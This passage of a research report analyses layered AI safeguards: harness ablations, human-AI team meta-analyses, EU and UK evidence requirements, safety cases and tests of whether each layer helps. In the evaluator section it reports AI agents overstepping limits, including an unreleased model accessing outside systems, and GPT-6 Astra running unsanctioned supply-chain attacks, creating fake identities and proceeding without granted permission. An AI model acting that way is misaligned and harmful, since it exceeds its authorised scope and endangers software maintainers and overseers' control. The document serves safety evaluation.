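|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | about $26,000 | about $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | about $41,000 | about $19,000 |
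| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | about $38,000 | about $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | about $50,000 | about $23,000 |

Each row compares the same model on the same games, so the difference is almost entirely due to the harness. It ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to about 80 at low effort. The Provider Adapter cost less every time, so extra spending can't explain the difference. The benefit of reasoning effort also depends on the harness. Raising effort from none to maximum added 27.5 points with the Standard harness but only 1.9 with the Provider Adapter, where the score was already close to its limit.

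The comparison doesn't show whether Astra needed both memory features or just one, because they changed together. Testing each feature separately would answer this.

It also doesn't show that the harness can solve the games by itself. Sol reached only 38.3% with much the same features, although that was on the public games and Astra's scores are from a semi-private set. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* rightly objects to the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, since Sol's score came from the Standard harness. But Astra still scored 62.7% on that harness, so the new model also made a very large difference, and the title gives the harness too much of the credit.

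The choice of baseline harness is also debatable. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so the Standard harness removes something Astra has learned to rely on. This is like removing one safeguard without retuning the others. A model trained to depend on its own notes might lose much less under that harness. ARC Prize now publishes both scores. It uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter to show what a model can do with its own company's features.

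Adding components to a model doesn't always help on the ARC-AGI-3 games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* describes a prize-winning entry whose best run had all of its extra components switched off.

### People and AI together

A person who works with an AI system can also be treated as a component. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment tested people alone, AI alone and people working with AI, so the paper could compare the combination with people alone and with whichever did better alone, people or AI.

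They measured the differences with Hedges' *g*, which is roughly

*g* = (average score of the combination − average score of the baseline) / standard deviation of the scores.

A *g* of 0.5 therefore means that the combination did better by half a standard deviation.

On average, combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39). The second comparison is slightly biased against the combinations, because whichever scored higher alone in an experiment was sometimes just luckier. Someone choosing between a person and an AI system also has to know in advance which is better at the task.

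The combination did worse than the better of the two by 0.27 when people chose from a fixed set of options, but better by 0.19 when they created something, such as text or images. That gain could be due to chance, since it came from only 34 results, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

Whether people or AI performed better alone mattered even more. When people were better, the combination outperformed them by 0.46, but when AI was better, the combination did worse than AI alone by 0.54. In one set of experiments, AI alone identified fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people alone with 55%, and the two together with 69%. For identifying birds, AI alone also scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the combination 90%. A person made the final decision in over 95% of the systems, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task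 are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

This matters for safety because companies often have a person approve an AI system's decisions. If the AI is usually right and the reviewer can't tell when it is wrong, the review may make the decisions worse. There can still be legal or ethical reasons to have a person in charge, but these experiments don't measure them.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI, with mostly new studies. Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53 but did worse than the better of people or AI alone by 0.35. Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduced that shortfall to 0.20. Results were better when people and AI did different parts of the task, which only three experiments in the earlier analysis had tried. This is promising, but those studies may have differed in other ways too.

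AI agents found the studies and extracted the data for the new analysis, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work. Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the analysis came with a measurement of the AI working alone, which the stricter comparison requires. The rest can show whether AI helped people, but not whether the people improved on the AI.

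## What must developers show to regulators and outside evaluators?

Regulators mostly want developers to show that a model is acceptably safe with all its safeguards in place. Some also want evidence about particular safeguards, especially those a developer relies on most. But neither the EU's code of practice for the most capable models nor the UK government's testing principles requires each safeguard to improve on the system without it, a test the FDA does apply to each drug in a combination.

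### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), part of a Code of Practice, describes one way to do this. Its drafters assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

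Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act's obligations bind these companies whether or not they sign. Following the Code isn't "conclusive evidence" that a company has met those obligations. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the Code's safety chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure these models.

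The central requirement concerns the overall result. Under the full text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company may release a model only if it has determined that each systemic risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. It must leave a safety margin in case its safeguards are weaker than they seemed. The chapter covers models and not the products built from them, but companies should consider the surrounding software because it affects how well the safeguards work.

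Here is how the Code treats the four comparisons introduced earlier:

| Comparison | What the Code provides |
|---|---|
| With the null baseline | Companies must compare the risks with safeguards in place and with the model "fully elicited" |
| With the strongest single component | No provision |
| With one component removed | No requirement, but varying the strength of safeguards is one suggested way to show that a test is sound |
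| With an earlier model | Companies can skip some duties if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed |

The first of these comparisons belongs in the Model Report, which a company normally has to give the AI Office by the time it releases a model. Elicitation means bringing out everything a model can do, for example by giving it tools or extra training. The gap between the two risk estimates shows roughly how much the safeguards together reduce risk, but not how much each one contributes.

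An appendix on testing covers evidence about single safeguards. The tests must be as broad and deep as is appropriate, given how far the company's conclusion "depends on the effectiveness of specific mitigations". In the invented bundle, classifier A stops every attack that filter B would stop. If the company's argument relies on A, the company has to test A thoroughly, including against people who are trying to get past it. B plays no part in the argument, so the company needs little evidence about it, and a useless layer may therefore get the least scrutiny.

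The rule requires companies to have the safeguards they need, but it doesn't forbid extra ones or demand proof that each is necessary. The best case for a stricter reading is that safeguards must be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose". Someone could argue that B isn't necessary because A provides all the protection, but that reading seems strained. The safety margin also has to allow for someone circumventing or disabling a safeguard, which is a reason to keep a backup.

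The Code has little on how safeguards affect ordinary users. Its preamble favours methods that reduce biological risks without unduly limiting useful biomedical work, but no measure limits false refusals or specifically calls for companies to report them. The company wouldn't have to justify B refusing four more harmless requests in every hundred. The preamble also gives some support for removing B, since it favours methods that achieve equal safety more efficiently. But the company would first have to update its Model Report if removing B materially undermined its reasons for calling the risks acceptable.

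Developers must provide some evidence about individual layers only after something has gone wrong. A company that reports a serious incident must analyse the root cause, including any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November 2026 the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent incidents and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. The answers might show which layers let an attack through, but not how many attacks those layers had stopped before.

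Companies also have to monitor their models after release. The AI Office told signatories at a July 2026 meeting that evidence of how people use a model can be used in the risk assessment, according to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*. Such evidence could help assess layers such as offline abuse detection, which testers can't measure with a list of prompts.

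Participants at the same meeting discussed marginal-risk clauses, which let a company judge its model by how much risk it adds to what rival models already pose. The AI Office will accept these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. Its caution makes sense because a poorly protected model can seem to add little risk when compared with a dangerous rival.

Much of this still relies on companies' own reports. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, joined by researchers and members of the European Parliament, ask the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims, including their evaluation results. Verification would be particularly useful for tests of single layers, because a developer can choose which configurations to run and which results to submit.

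### Voluntary guidance in the UK and the US

The UK's AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced models and their safeguards. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, and which attackers they must withstand.
2. List the safeguards they plan to use.
3. Gather evidence that the safeguards work, with help from outsiders.
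4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

The evidence can include attacks on "either all safeguards combined or individual components", so a developer could follow the advice by attacking only the whole system. None of the five steps calls for testing the system with and without each layer. The final decision is whether the safeguards as a group meet the requirements from the first step. Recommending both kinds of test would be better, because neither can replace the other.

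The institute also distinguishes safeguards by purpose. System safeguards stop a user from getting harmful help, access safeguards keep dangerous users out, and maintenance safeguards keep the others effective over time. A programme for finding and fixing new jailbreaks is a maintenance safeguard. It would add nothing in a one-day test on a fixed list of attacks, so a fair test would have to run longer.

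In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published AI 800-1, voluntary draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models. It treats measuring a model's capabilities as part of assessing the risk of misuse. *Response to the RFC on U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's AI-800-1*, from the think tank IAPS, recommended measuring capabilities both in absolute terms and conditional on the system's components, because what a model can do depends partly on things like its access to tools. This is close to testing different configurations, but it was a suggestion to the drafters and concerned what makes a model more capable, not what each safeguard adds.

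### What companies promise

Developers' own frameworks mostly set a standard for safeguards as a group. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company releases a model with a high level of dangerous capability. A model that reaches the next level, "Critical", also needs such safeguards during development.

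*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, argues that OpenAI doesn't explain how much assurance would be enough, and that it generally treats several alternative kinds of safeguard as sufficient. The first criticism applies to single layers as well as to the whole bundle of safeguards, because without a required level of assurance, nobody can tell whether the bundle would still meet it with one layer removed.

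In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the models subject to the EU's rules and to California's law on frontier AI. OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. By August the company was rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), so the standard may change.

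The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) compares OpenAI's framework with the EU Code and other developers' frameworks, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework 3.0. Anthropic's version 2.2, which the company replaced in February 2026, came closest to a rule about single layers. For models that needed its stronger protections, it called for a series of defences, each designed to catch attempts that might get past the earlier ones. However, a layer designed for this purpose may still catch nothing new. Google DeepMind's version 3.0 requires a safety case before the general release of a model that reaches one of its capability thresholds, but this is again an argument about the safeguards together.

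A company can rewrite its own framework, so these promises are weaker than law, but they can acquire legal force. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed 12 frameworks, notes that new legislation increasingly builds such frameworks into reporting requirements. California's law requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. If a developer's framework promised to test every layer separately, that promise could become enforceable.

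### Where one layer enters a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the idea to safety-critical industries. The argument starts with a claim about the whole system and divides it into smaller claims until evidence supports each one.

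Suppose the developer of the invented bundle must keep the attack success rate at or below 0.15. In the simplest safety case, the developer cites the bundle's measured rate of 0.10 and argues that the test attacks were at least as hard to stop as real ones, without making any claim about A or B. The developer could also leave B out and cite the rate with A alone, which is also 0.10.

If the limit were 0.08, the developer would need B to help. The developer could estimate a rate of about 0.06 for the pair from separate tests of A and B, but only by assuming that the two miss attacks independently. The measured rate of 0.10 shows that this assumption is false and that the pair exceeds the limit. A safety case of this kind needs evidence about how the layers work together as well as evidence about each layer.

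The developer could also claim that B provides some protection if A fails, because B alone lowers the attack success rate from 0.70 to 0.40. The developer can support that claim only by testing the system with A off. A rate of 0.40 would still be far above either limit, so the safety case would also need to show that the developer would notice and repair the fault quickly.

The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents an example safety case for safeguards against misuse. A hypothetical developer tests the components separately, combines the results into one estimate of how much effort an attacker would need, and uses that estimate to judge how much the safeguards discourage misuse. Testing components separately is practical when they do very different jobs, such as blocking answers and banning accounts. The assembled system still needs to be checked, because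 estimates from separate tests can be too optimistic, as Alotaibi and Ahmed found.

Safety cases matter more as models become more dangerous. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* reports that four companies say their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities. These companies can no longer argue that such models are safe because they lack those capabilities, so they have to show that their safeguards are adequate. The article says that OpenAI, and especially Anthropic, have a reasonable plan based on classifiers and decent evidence of robustness, but not a full safety case.

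A developer may need a safety case for training as well as for release, which OpenAI discussed in a September 2026 statement. In August, OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during internal cyber tests. eWeek reports that the company was tightening network access, permissions and the sandboxes that isolate a model from other systems. Filters on users' requests wouldn't help a safety case for such a run, because there are no users. The developer would have to argue that the model couldn't get out, and a claim about the sandbox alone would need evidence that the sandbox holds even if the model is given a permission by mistake.

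### Why evaluators switch safeguards off

If a protected model gives no useful help with a cyberattack, the tester can't tell whether the model lacks the skill or a classifier blocked the answer. Testing the model with the classifiers off settles this. It also shows what someone could do with the model after getting past the safeguards, or after stealing the model and running it without them.

The EU Code provides for this kind of test. With some exceptions, companies must give outside evaluators access to both the most capable version of a model on the market and the corresponding version with "the fewest safety mitigations". The second could be a "helpful-only" model, which has little or no training to refuse requests. This baseline has fewer safeguards than the finished model with only its filters removed.

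The AI Security Institute regularly tests models this way. When it ran GPT-5.6 Sol against a simulated computer network, it disabled the model's cyber classifiers "to measure underlying capability", according to OpenAI. The institute also gave the agents live internet access, as a human attacker would have. Sol took two unsanctioned actions while looking for a way into the network. The institute considers it a possible cause that the testers hadn't explicitly told the agents how they could use the internet.

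Most of the incidents in the institute's wider report involved Claude Mythos 5. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, found it unsurprising that agents with open internet access and no cyber classifiers attacked real targets. The incidents are worrying evidence about the models and the test setup, but they don't show that the classifiers failed.

On 28 September 2026, the AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people install. Astra carried out these attacks without being asked, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. TNW reported that, with its cyber classifiers off, Astra completed attacks on targets outside the permitted scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Socket, a software security company, reported in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply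 Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that Astra also created fake identities and sometimes asked for permission but continued without getting it.

These results are a good reason to worry about Astra's behaviour, but they describe the model, not the product OpenAI deployed. They also can't show how much the classifiers contribute. The published figure is consistent with classifiers that stop nine in ten of these attacks, which would cut the rate to about 3%, and with classifiers that stop none, which would leave it at 29.2%. The second possibility is plausible because a classifier trained to recognise harmful requests from users might miss an attack that begins with a legitimate task.

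A direct test would be to run the same simulation with Astra's classifiers on and then off, and count how many legitimate tasks the agent completes each time. Turning off one classifier at a time could then show what each one adds.

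## Must every layer improve on the system without it?

Suppose a developer switches off each safeguard in turn and finds that removing one of them lets no more attacks through. Whether to remove it for good depends on what the developer expects of a layer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) complains that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". People who do judge layered systems mostly use one of four standards, which can lead to different conclusions about the same layer.

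### Four standards

The most lenient standard requires only that the layers together improve on the system without any of them. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) uses this standard for a system that checks an AI agent's permissions, validates its actions and asks for confirmation. The researchers designed tests with individual checks switched off but left them for later, because comparing the system with all its outer layers to the system with none already supported their main claims.

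Another standard is that the bundle must beat its strongest single component. Alotaibi and Ahmed apply it, pointing out that in each of their four pairs, adding the second layer increases computation and refusals without improving on the stronger layer alone. A large bundle can meet this standard even if one layer does nothing, though, because two other layers can together beat the strongest component.

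Under the component test, every layer must improve the system, as the FDA requires of each drug in a combination. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026) proposes a similar test for AI safeguards, an automated check that flags any stage whose judgements do no better than a fixed answer. A developer could still keep a flagged stage for another, declared reason. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) suggests a milder rule of crediting a safeguard only if tests show that it works under realistic failures. A developer could presumably keep an untested layer but not count on it. Srivastava acknowledges that nobody has validated this framework empirically.

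The remaining option is to consider only the risk left in the whole system. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, build their argument on the claim that an assistant with safeguards doesn't raise the risk of large-scale harm above a set threshold. No layer has to contribute anything by itself, although account banning is tested separately. In the main test, the system notifies attackers when it would have banned them and adds to their recorded time instead of banning them. A second team works out how long a real ban would delay an attacker.

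*Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) also treats the whole system's detection rate as the right basis for claims about layered defences, but it calculates that rate from a model. In one example, AI assistance cuts the misses of each of three layers by 30%, so together they miss 0.7³, or about a third, of what they missed before. This assumes that the layers miss attacks independently, which real layers rarely do.

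### The case for testing each layer

A layer that stops no attacks can still make a system refuse many harmless requests. The refusal prompt in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study gave no protection against their longer search, but it raised refusals of harmless OR-Bench requests from 16% to 86%. Layers also add delay and expense. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, produced in partnership with NVIDIA, describes a guardrail as "a tax on every request" because it adds both without adding a feature that a user asked for.

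Faults in idle layers can also go unnoticed. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş studied BARBICAN, a gateway their group built to keep malicious instructions away from an AI agent's tools. Its early stages decide the clear cases and send borderline ones to a classifier. A wrong setting had garbled the input so badly that the classifier ranked prompts worse than chance. Correcting the setting made the classifier much more accurate, but the gateway became very slightly worse.

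This happened because the classifier's verdicts hardly mattered. In a test of 25,000 prompts, the classifier received 7,453, of which 97% were malicious. The gateway blocked nearly all 7,453 whatever the classifier decided. A "harmless" verdict could release only 152 prompts, and all of them were attacks, so even a perfect classifier would have done no better than one that flagged everything.

An ordinary ablation could have given the opposite impression. When the researchers switched the classifier off and let the prompts it would have checked continue as if allowed, the gateway's decision changed on 674 prompts, almost always for the worse. When they left those prompts unresolved, so that the gateway blocked most of them by default, 135 decisions changed. When the gateway followed its own procedure for a missing classifier, only 12 changed. A tester who compares a system with and without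 a layer therefore has to specify what happens to the requests that the layer would have checked. Of the 19 published layered defences that Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş reviewed, only one specified this fully.

They recommend a second test, in which the layer stays in place but always gives the same verdict, first "harmful" and then "harmless". If the real layer can't beat the better of these two constants, its judgement adds nothing to the system's accuracy. Llama Guard 3 passed this test in a simulated gateway made from public classifiers, getting 519 more decisions right than the better constant.

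An idle layer may also start to do harm when a developer changes something else. BARBICAN improved when the researchers put a stronger classifier, Prompt Guard 2, in one of its earlier stages. They then put it in the idle stage too. The new scores from the earlier stage opened a release route that had let nothing through in the original system, and the share of attacks caught fell from 81.3% to 75.9%.

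### Objections and replies

The main objection to this requirement is that a backup shows no gain until another layer fails. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) recommends several safeguards because if one fails, the others may still prevent harm. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, treats each safeguard's limitations as reasons to add protection elsewhere, not to leave a layer out.

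A developer can answer this objection by testing the backup with the main layer disabled. In the invented bundle, switching off classifier A shows that filter B alone cuts attack success by 30 points. Because the difference is so large, about 40 independent attempts per arm would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting it.

Srivastava's formula for the expected loss from a failure helps explain why the tester has to cause the failure:

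expected loss = Pr[failure] × Pr[harm | failure] × average severity of the harm.

A backup lowers the middle term, which can be observed in normal operation only if failures happen. Suppose a company's server is meant to reject refunds above a limit, even if the company's AI agent requests them. If the agent never exceeds the limit, months of successful refunds don't show whether the server's check works, so a tester has to request a refund above the limit.

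Disabling A shows what B would do during an outage of A, but it doesn't imitate every failure. B misses every attack that A misses, so it is no backup against people who learn to evade A. B also wouldn't help if a common cause disabled both.

Another objection is that threats change. The likelihood filter in Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack had no clear effect on their longer search, but it cut the success rate of an older kind of attack from 32% to zero without adding any refusals in their tests. A developer who removed it after the first result would have lost complete protection against the second. (The guard classifier also stopped the older attack, so this matters only if the guard is absent or fails.)

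This is a good reason to keep a lightweight filter against a known threat that could return, but a poor reason to keep a layer against no particular threat, because the same argument would justify keeping anything. *The Role of Defense in Depth in a Risk-Informed Regulatory System*, a 1999 NRC letter about US nuclear safety rules, describes a similar debate. "Structuralists" see multiple, redundant protections as the way to meet safety objectives, while "rationalists" see them as compensation for what a risk analysis gets wrong or leaves out. The letter recommends limits of "necessity and sufficiency" on extra layers, related to how uncertain the risk analysis is.

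Uncertainty also comes up repeatedly among the reasons for layered protection that the NRC collected. AI developers have much less experience of failures than nuclear engineers, so on the rationalist view they have a strong case for backups. But they should still be able to say what each backup is for.

The third objection is that rare failures are expensive to measure, since few developers can pay skilled attackers to make tens of thousands of attempts. But a developer can make failures more common by disabling other layers, or can make the layer return one fixed verdict, then another, and check whether any of the system's decisions change. The developer can also measure how often the layer refuses harmless requests, because these are plentiful. Weak evidence of a benefit may be enough if a filter refuses one harmless request in 100,000, but the developer should want much better evidence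 if it refuses one in 50.

Finally, waiting for proof that a layer helps may delay protection. If people are already using a new jailbreak, a developer shouldn't spend a month on a factorial experiment before blocking it. But the developer can add a filter immediately and set a date by which it must pass a test or be removed. When the danger is less urgent, the developer can first run the filter without blocking anything and record which requests it would have refused.

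### Four layers under the four standards

Take a base model with a main classifier that already brings attack success within the developer's limit. The developer considers adding one of four layers:

- a backup that stops nothing the main classifier misses;
- a cheap screen that decides which requests the main classifier must check;
- a filter for one rare threat, which the test attacks don't include;
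- a strict filter that stops one more attack in a thousand and refuses 5% of harmless requests.

Here are the results if the developer measures only attack success, with enough attempts to detect small differences and assuming the screen clears very few attacks:

| Added layer | Bundle beats the base model | Bundle beats the main classifier alone | Layer stops extra attacks | Remaining risk is within the limit |
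|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant backup | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Cheap screen | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Filter for a rare threat | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Strict filter | Yes | Yes, barely | Yes, barely | Yes |

The strict filter is the only layer that meets all four standards, and it is probably the one the developer should reject. Every layer passes the null baseline and the remaining-risk standard, but the other two standards exclude three layers that may be worth having. A component test is therefore useful only if it measures how well a layer serves its purpose and accounts for the layer's drawbacks.

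Testing the backup means attacking the system with the main classifier off. Testing the layer for the rare threat means using attacks of that kind with the other layers on. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* takes this approach, testing each check only on the scenarios relevant to it. The strict filter needs to be compared with the main classifier at the same false refusal rate.

A layer can also have benefits that a security test doesn't measure. In *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety*, the average quality score of the agent's reports rose by about 15% as the researchers added guards. If a developer keeps a layer because it improves quality, the test should measure quality.

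### Non-inferiority and the cheap screen

The low-compute screen should save computation without making the system much less safe. An ordinary significance test is the wrong way to check the effect on safety, because a developer could get "no significant difference" by using a small sample.

A non-inferiority test uses the rule that Krishnamachari recommends for claiming no important difference. Before testing, the developer sets a margin, which is the largest acceptable increase in attack success. The screen passes only if the whole confidence interval for the increase lies below the margin.

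Suppose the margin is 0.5 percentage points. The developer runs the main classifier on every attack, including those the screen cleared, which would normally never reach it, and counts how many of these cleared attacks the classifier catches. The table uses approximate one-sided 95% upper limits and assumes the attacks are independent.

| Attacks tested | Extra misses caused by the screen | Measured increase | Upper limit | Result |
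|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 points | Borderline |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.20 points | 0.63 points | Not shown to be safe enough |
| 2,000 | 2 | 0.10 points | 0.31 points | Passes |

The screen fails with 1,000 attacks even though the measured increase is well below the margin, because the true increase could plausibly be larger than the developer will accept. This standard is hard for real systems to meet. The published results for Anthropic's two-stage cascade, for example, include too few vulnerabilities to establish non-inferiority with any reasonable margin.

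The allowed margin should depend on the stakes. A loss of half a point might be acceptable for a filter against insults but not for one against biological weapons. Small losses can also add up, and if ten updates in a row each pass with a loss of half a point, the final system is five points worse than the original. Comparing every update with the same reference system prevents this. The test should also include attackers who look for prompts that the screen clears.

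### How many answers is one prevented attack worth?

A filter that reduces both successful attacks and useful answers requires a different calculation. Suppose it raises false refusals by 0.1 percentage points and cuts attack success by 1 percentage point. Over a million harmless requests, it wrongly refuses 1,000 more. If the traffic also includes 100 harmful attempts, it prevents one successful attack on average. The filter is worth having only if preventing that attack is worth more than the 1,000 lost answers plus the cost of running the filter.

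In general, a layer pays if

*H* × *s* × *V* > *N* × *r* × *a* + *C*,

where *H* is the number of harmful attempts, *s* is the cut in attack success and *V* is the value of preventing one success. On the other side, *N* is the number of harmless requests, *r* is the rise in false refusals, *a* is the value of a lost answer and *C* is the running cost. If a lost answer costs a user 10 cents and the filter costs $100 to run on this traffic, a successful attack has to do more than $200 of harm. Preventing a serious fraud would easily justify the filter, but preventing a rude poem would not.

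The result depends heavily on how common attacks are. With 10,000 harmful attempts among the million harmless requests, the filter would prevent 100 successful attacks, with 10 answers lost for each one prevented. With only one attempt, that ratio would rise to 100,000 to one.

The same calculation can compare real safeguards. Here are two from Alotaibi and Ahmed's longer search, for a million harmless requests and 100 harmful attempts:

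| Safeguard | Answers lost | Successes prevented | Answers lost per prevented success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard classifier | 180,000 | 71 | about 2,500 |
| Voting defence | 120,000 | 9 | about 13,000 |

The guard refuses more harmless requests, but it loses far fewer answers for the same amount of protection. The losses would be far lower on ordinary traffic, because the harmless requests tested here were counterparts to harmful ones. They would also change with the attack. Against the second search, the guard's advantage over no safeguard was only about 3 points, so the same amount of protection would mean losing about 60,000 answers.

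Counting prevented successes can overstate the benefit if attackers keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, an attacker needs 10 attempts on average, and cutting the chance to 9% raises that to about 11. A determined attacker still succeeds after slightly more work. Clymer and colleagues therefore measure the benefit by the effort attackers need, and combine this with expert estimates of how long novices with less than $30,000 would persist. Harmless users can try again too, so a refusal may only delay their answer by a minute.

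Srivastava rejects part of this approach, because the framework doesn't convert non-financial harms into money or let a business benefit offset a prohibited harm. Nobody can put a convincing price on a mass-casualty attack, but a developer can still compare two filters that protect against the same harm by calculating how many answers are lost per prevented success.

The acceptable number will vary between products. Artificial Analysis recommends leaning towards whichever error is less serious, so a few more misses would be acceptable in a consumer chat service, and more refusals would be acceptable in a clinical tool.

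### Who should have to prove what?

Whoever proposes a new layer should bear the burden of proof. They should say which threat or failure it is for, show that it works in that case, and report how many refusals and how much delay it causes. The more it hinders users, the stronger the evidence should be. In an emergency, the layer can be added before it is tested, but it should still be tested afterwards.

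The burden of proof for removing a layer should depend on the possible harm. If the layer protects against severe misuse, anyone who wants to remove it should show that the remaining risk would stay within the limit, even if another layer fails. If it protects only against minor harm and refuses many harmless requests, anyone who wants to keep it should justify those refusals.

If only removing a layer required evidence, useless layers would accumulate. Adding a layer might take an afternoon, while showing that the system is nearly as safe without it could take tens of thousands of attempts. Removing a layer would rarely be worth that effort, even if nobody had ever shown that the layer helped.

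Srivastava's proposal could limit this. Each piece of evidence has an expiry date and a record of the configuration it came from, and a change to one part invalidates only the evidence that depends on that part. A developer who wanted to keep a layer would have to renew the evidence for it periodically, so doing nothing would no longer favour keeping it.

The evidence must also be treated as out of date when the surrounding system changes. Lee and colleagues argue that nobody can certify guardrails independently of the model they protect. BARBICAN's history shows that changes to other layers matter too. In an early version, a "harmless" verdict from the classifier could release 3,309 harmless prompts. After the developers removed test prompts from the gateway's memory of known attacks, such a verdict could release none. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş designed their automated check to run on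 every code change and detect when a layer has lost its influence.
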